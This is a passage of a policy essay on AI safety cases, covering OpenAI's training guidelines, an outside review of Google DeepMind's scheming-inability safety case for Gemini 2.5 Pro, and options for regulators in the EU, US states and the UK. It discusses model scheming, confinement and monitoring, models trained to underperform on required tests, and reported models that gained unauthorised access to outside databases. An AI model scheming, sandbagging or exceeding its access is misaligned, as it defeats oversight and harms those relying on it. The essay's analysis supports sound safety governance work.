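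OpenAI has concentrated on training. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, state that structured safety documentation "should be required" before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. They describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses the risks of deployed models, including some that it uses only internally.

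卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that, under the new process, the documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, confines it and monitors it. Someone other than the author then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected training pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run when a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument.

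This process goes beyond what Buhl and colleagues sketched. The dissent is a kind of in-house risk case, and it directly addresses Greenblatt's worry about researchers who only argue for safety. The roles are less clearly separated, however. According to 凤凰网, senior research managers responsible for a training run are also accountable for its safety argument, including in their performance reviews, so one of the people with a veto may have a strong interest in finishing the run. The head of safety can still stop the run alone, if willing to take the blame for the delay.

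The content falls further short of the definition, as OpenAI concedes in its wording. Many of the guidelines describe good practice, such as testing the model's confinement for weaknesses and keeping records that nobody can alter. A team could follow all of them without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. When 卜 and 凤凰网 reported on the guidelines, OpenAI was still putting them into effect.

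### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Companies have published few documents that outsiders can use to test the claims made for safety cases. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one, a safety case in which it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for checking whether any credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

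Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the safety case. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. The team then examined its scope, worked out how the model might cause harm, checked each step of the argument, weighed the evidence, and built three "counter-cases" against the conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the bias of authors who wanted to show that it was.

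The reviewers' most basic concern was that they couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a piece of research. They judged it by the standards appropriate to a deployment decision, so their other criticisms may be too harsh if it was only research.

The scope was also unclear. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It didn't specify whether "the model" included the tools and memory that people might connect to it, which is an example of Long's boundary problem. It also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

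Barrett and colleagues also found that an important step had too little support. Google DeepMind had assumed that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional ability to do so. Barrett and colleagues gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike loss is well above the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss is below it. The two cases show that someone with access to an important system can do great damage without hiding anything, though both were accidents and so do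 not show that deliberate sabotage would be easy.

The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those particular tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

This is the best evidence so far that writing out the argument exposes its gaps. The reviewers could challenge the assumption about human oversight because Google DeepMind had written it down, and they praised the company for being unusually explicit and for identifying some of the weaknesses itself. But the company had not fixed those weaknesses or explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. In this instance, the benefit that Buhl and colleagues attribute to writing a safety case depended on giving it to people with no stake in the conclusion.

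Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state which decision a safety case supports, define the harm it covers, describe the system and its surroundings, and explain how long the conclusion will hold. They also want developers to say how confident they are and which parts they consider weakest. They recommend that reviewers assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's assessment, and that they write counter-cases. If a company has good reason to keep evidence secret, they recommend that it say the evidence exists and show it to trusted reviewers. One round of review took about four person-months, and the team leaves open whether outsiders could work fast enough for companies under intense commercial pressure to release.

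## The argument for safety cases in AI regulation

So far, AI companies have written safety cases voluntarily. Buhl and colleagues propose two ways a regulator could use them, which differ in what happens to a developer whose argument is weak.

Under the first approach, developers must submit a safety case when they release a frontier system, but the regulator cannot penalise them or block the release. Officials learn what the best-informed companies are doing, and can use this to write rules for less advanced systems. They also practise reviewing safety cases before much depends on their verdict, and the government can give them more powers later if the risks prove serious. But developers have little reason to make the argument convincing, since a poor safety case carries no penalty.

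A developer can also use a safety case to show that it has met a legal duty to manage risk. A regulator might enforce this duty through licences, as British nuclear and offshore regulators do, or read the safety case after an accident to judge whether the company was negligent. Relying on liability doesn't delay releases, but nobody outside the company has to read the safety case until someone has been hurt. Liability is also a weak deterrent to the disasters Buhl and colleagues have in mind, because few companies could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

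### A required test or a duty to show low risk

The main alternative to requiring safety cases is to set prescriptive rules. Suppose lawmakers worry that a model could help a non-expert attack a power grid. Under prescriptive rules, they could require every developer to run a named set of hacking exercises, and forbid the release of any model that solves more than a fifth of them. Under a safety case requirement, they could have the developer show that the risk of such an attack is acceptably low, using whatever tests and safeguards it thinks best.

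A duty to show that a model is safe copes better with change than a rule that blocks any model able to solve a fixed set of exercises. A model might fail the exercises only because the testers gave it poor tools, and the rule would still allow its release. Under the duty, the developer would have to explain why the testers had seen the model's best performance. Once most new models can solve the exercises, the regulator has to rewrite the rule or block them all, whereas a developer under the duty can argue that its safeguards make the model safe. The duty also gives a company that invents a better test a reason to use it, and it makes the company responsible for finding adequate precautions. The company usually knows more about its system than the regulator does.

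The rule is easier for outsiders to check because it is short and public, while a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions, or submit to audits. This would help, although outsiders would find it hard to judge an explanation without seeing the evidence. The rule also treats models with the same score alike, whereas competent reviewers could disagree about the same safety case. The rule usually costs developers less and gives them more legal certainty, unless it forces them to run useless tests.

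Buhl and colleagues leave open three points about the choice between setting specific rules and requiring safety cases. Developers could game either approach, by training a model to do badly on the particular exercises a rule requires or by writing a persuasive but inadequate safety case. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of a rule, but a reviewer's discretion over safety cases leaves more room for favours. Officials may also learn less about adequate safety if they never have to work out what it looks like.

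The third point is the regulator's workload. A rule takes a lot of work to write and keep up to date but little to enforce, while every safety case needs its own review. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming took about four person-months. At that rate, if twelve developers each submitted four safety cases a year, the regulator would need 16 full-time reviewers. That is a small staff for a national regulator, but the review covered only one kind of risk, so the actual number would probably be several times higher.

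### Whether the six conditions hold

Buhl and colleagues think neither rules nor safety cases are better in general. They list six conditions that favour safety cases, and conclude that the frontier AI industry meets them well enough. The regulator's capacity is not among the six, because officials need it under both approaches, either to write rules or to enforce safety cases.

Frontier AI still meets the first condition, that rules are hard to write. The systems are new, general-purpose and poorly understood, and they have no standard design. Developers themselves struggle to say where the limits should be. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers gave every developer less than 25% for how well it defined the risks it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. This lack of clear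 limits makes precise rules hard to write, but it also makes safety cases hard to review, because the reviewer has to decide what counts as acceptable.

The second condition is that rules are slow to change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task as one AI can complete if it succeeds half the time. If this pace continued, a rule that took two years to revise would govern models that handle tasks about a hundred times longer than those its writers had in mind. This growth indicates how quickly a fixed test could become too easy, though task length does not measure danger.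 Legislatures can avoid some of the delay by letting an agency set the technical details. In the United States, Congress would first have to pass a law to do this, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled.

Developers also remain better informed than governments, although the gap has narrowed since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute can now find out for itself when a model can break into its hardest test network. But it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models before release. Buhl and colleagues also point out that some of what developers know is hard to pass on even when they are willing to share it.

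Buhl and colleagues called the fourth condition, high risk, only "possible" because experts disagreed. The evidence is stronger now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes formerly hypothetical risks as serious and documented, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents make the condition more plausible but do not prove that it holds, because they were far smaller than the catastrophes the proposal is meant to prevent.

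Whether there are few developers depends on whom one counts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that had published a safety policy by 2025, a manageable number for a regulator, but none of them is Chinese. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), warns that Chinese developers increasingly publish the weights of their models (the numbers that training produces), which makes the models easy to adopt and hard to control. It adds that most of the firms behind the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Britain could require a licence for what those firms sell there, but it could not recall a model that anyone can download.

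The last condition is that developers can afford the cost, and the leading ones probably can. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The same paperwork might be a much heavier burden for a start-up trying to catch up.

Most of the conditions therefore hold for the leading companies. But these conditions are mainly reasons to expect rules to work badly, and safety cases could work badly too. If nobody can write an adequate safety case for a dangerous model, a legal duty to write one amounts to a ban until somebody can. Buhl and colleagues accept this consequence, but a legislature would have to accept it too, and that is a much larger decision than choosing between two ways of showing compliance.

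### Turning safety cases into rules

Buhl and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches. Regulators could use safety cases for the most advanced systems, find out which precautions work, and then require those precautions for later systems with similar capabilities. After reviewing several safety cases for models that can help amateur hackers, for example, a regulator might require every developer of such a model to monitor accounts in a particular way.

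Feakins and colleagues object to a similar idea in the 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, which suggested turning safety case arguments into hard standards. They point out that such standards are static, whereas engineers are supposed to keep revising a safety case as the system and its surroundings change. In their view, turning the argument into a fixed rule removes the flexibility that justified using a safety case.

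This objection is strongest where safety depends on the setting as well as on the model's abilities. Account monitoring may be enough for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it is useless for an equally capable model that people can download. Someone may also discover a jailbreak that defeats a safeguard reviewers accepted a year earlier. A rule that required the safeguard without stating the assumptions behind it would then give false assurance.

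Yet under the six conditions, rules suit older capability levels better. By the time a capability is no longer new, more developers have it, some of them have little money, and experts understand it better. British offshore law already combines rules with safety cases. A regulator could answer much of the objection by writing the original safety case's scope into the rule, so that a developer whose system falls outside it has to write a new argument. Time is a harder problem, because at the pace METR reports, officials would have perhaps a year to learn from one generation of safety cases before its capabilities became ordinary.

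### Who would review the safety cases

Buhl and colleagues describe three institutional challenges for regulators but treat only the first as a prerequisite. A government that wants to base decisions on safety cases needs to appoint or create a body to review them. This body must be able to store the safety cases securely, because they will probably contain trade secrets and sensitive details about dangerous capabilities. It may also need an appeals process and regular audits.

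The second challenge is expertise. Buhl and colleagues think the reviewing body should have access to the models, powers to demand information, and possibly salaries above the usual government level. They say an effective review system is "not a prerequisite", because reviewers will learn by practising, and suggest starting with a provisional body that only gives advice. But they also say that safety cases need a capable reviewer to achieve their goals, and that using safety cases may be inadvisable if the challenges remain unaddressed.

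These statements are consistent only if the regulator's powers grow with its skill. A regulator can be inexperienced if it merely collects safety cases, but it needs expertise to issue licences, because the public will take its approval to mean that somebody competent has checked. The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off on the aircraft's safety case without a proper review, so its approval was not good evidence that the aircraft was safe.

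There are few experts, and companies want to hire them too. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, while another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise but is not a regulator. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many British regulators deal with some of AI's harms but that no single body co-ordinates their work.

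The third challenge is to involve outside organisations, which could help a regulator much as they could help a company's board, though Buhl and colleagues say regulators need not wait for these organisations. Interest in this kind of work has grown since 2024. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the proposal, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how outsiders could assess leading companies' safety and security practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

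### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring an argument. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, and a code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. A developer that follows the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the code. In it, the company says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. This resembles the conclusion and scope of a safety case. OpenAI also says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it makes that judgement itself and does not need a licence from the AI Office for each release.

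California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Singer and colleagues write that it relies on companies to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework and system cards that evaluate their models' capabilities and risks. A developer can describe a risk fully in a system card without arguing that the risk is acceptable.

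Illinois has followed with a similar law. In *Policy on AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei calls the three state laws "transparency legislation" and argues that it is time to go further. The laws resemble the first use that Buhl and colleagues proposed, except that officials receive the evidence without an argument connecting it to a conclusion. Regulators who rely on a company's own framework also depend on its wording. The researchers who scored the frameworks in 2025 found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for significant actions, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

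The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps, including the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". Filling this gap would take more than disclosure, because evidence can prove a system safe only as part of an argument. The committee's wording does not specify whether the developer would have to write that argument. Several of the other gaps are things a safety case regime would need: a definition of acceptable risk, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop deployment. The committee also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The second use of safety cases that Buhl and colleagues describe would let regulators check, before anyone was harmed, whether a company had met such a duty.

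### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Stanton, developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Other limits would slow both the industry's overall progress and the use of AI to improve AI.

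This plan gives the government much more power than the state laws do, but it does not clearly require a safety case. The government would block a model after finding an unacceptable risk, so a model of uncertain safety might still be released, whereas under a safety case regime that uncertainty would count against the developer. The difference is plainer in Anthropic's draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to stop a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage (Neely 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*).

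In June, Amodei had named the Federal Aviation Administration as the model for regulating AI. Airliners are certified mostly against prescriptive standards, so this comparison also supports tests set by the authorities over arguments written by the developer. OpenAI's leaders are closer to the idea of a safety case. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that they think companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

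David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that AI companies may want rules that protect their market position and keep out new competitors. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the industry doesn't need to capture rules it created. Neely warns that companies drafting their own regulation tend to set standards they can meet.

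Amodei answers that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation alone, because one careless company could endanger the public. His plan would also let the government block Anthropic's models, and the company has delayed training its next one from November to January. This is some evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't refute the charge, because a burden on every developer can still help the richest. Karpf also observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

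Safety cases would change where the industry has influence. If the law gave developers a general duty to show that risk is low, lobbyists could not write an easy test into it, but each developer would choose the tests for its own safety case. The regulator would need enough knowledge of its own to recognise when a developer had chosen tests that made its model look safer than it is. Mandatory government testing, the second of Amodei's principles, would help supply that knowledge, and regulators could use the results to challenge a developer's safety case.
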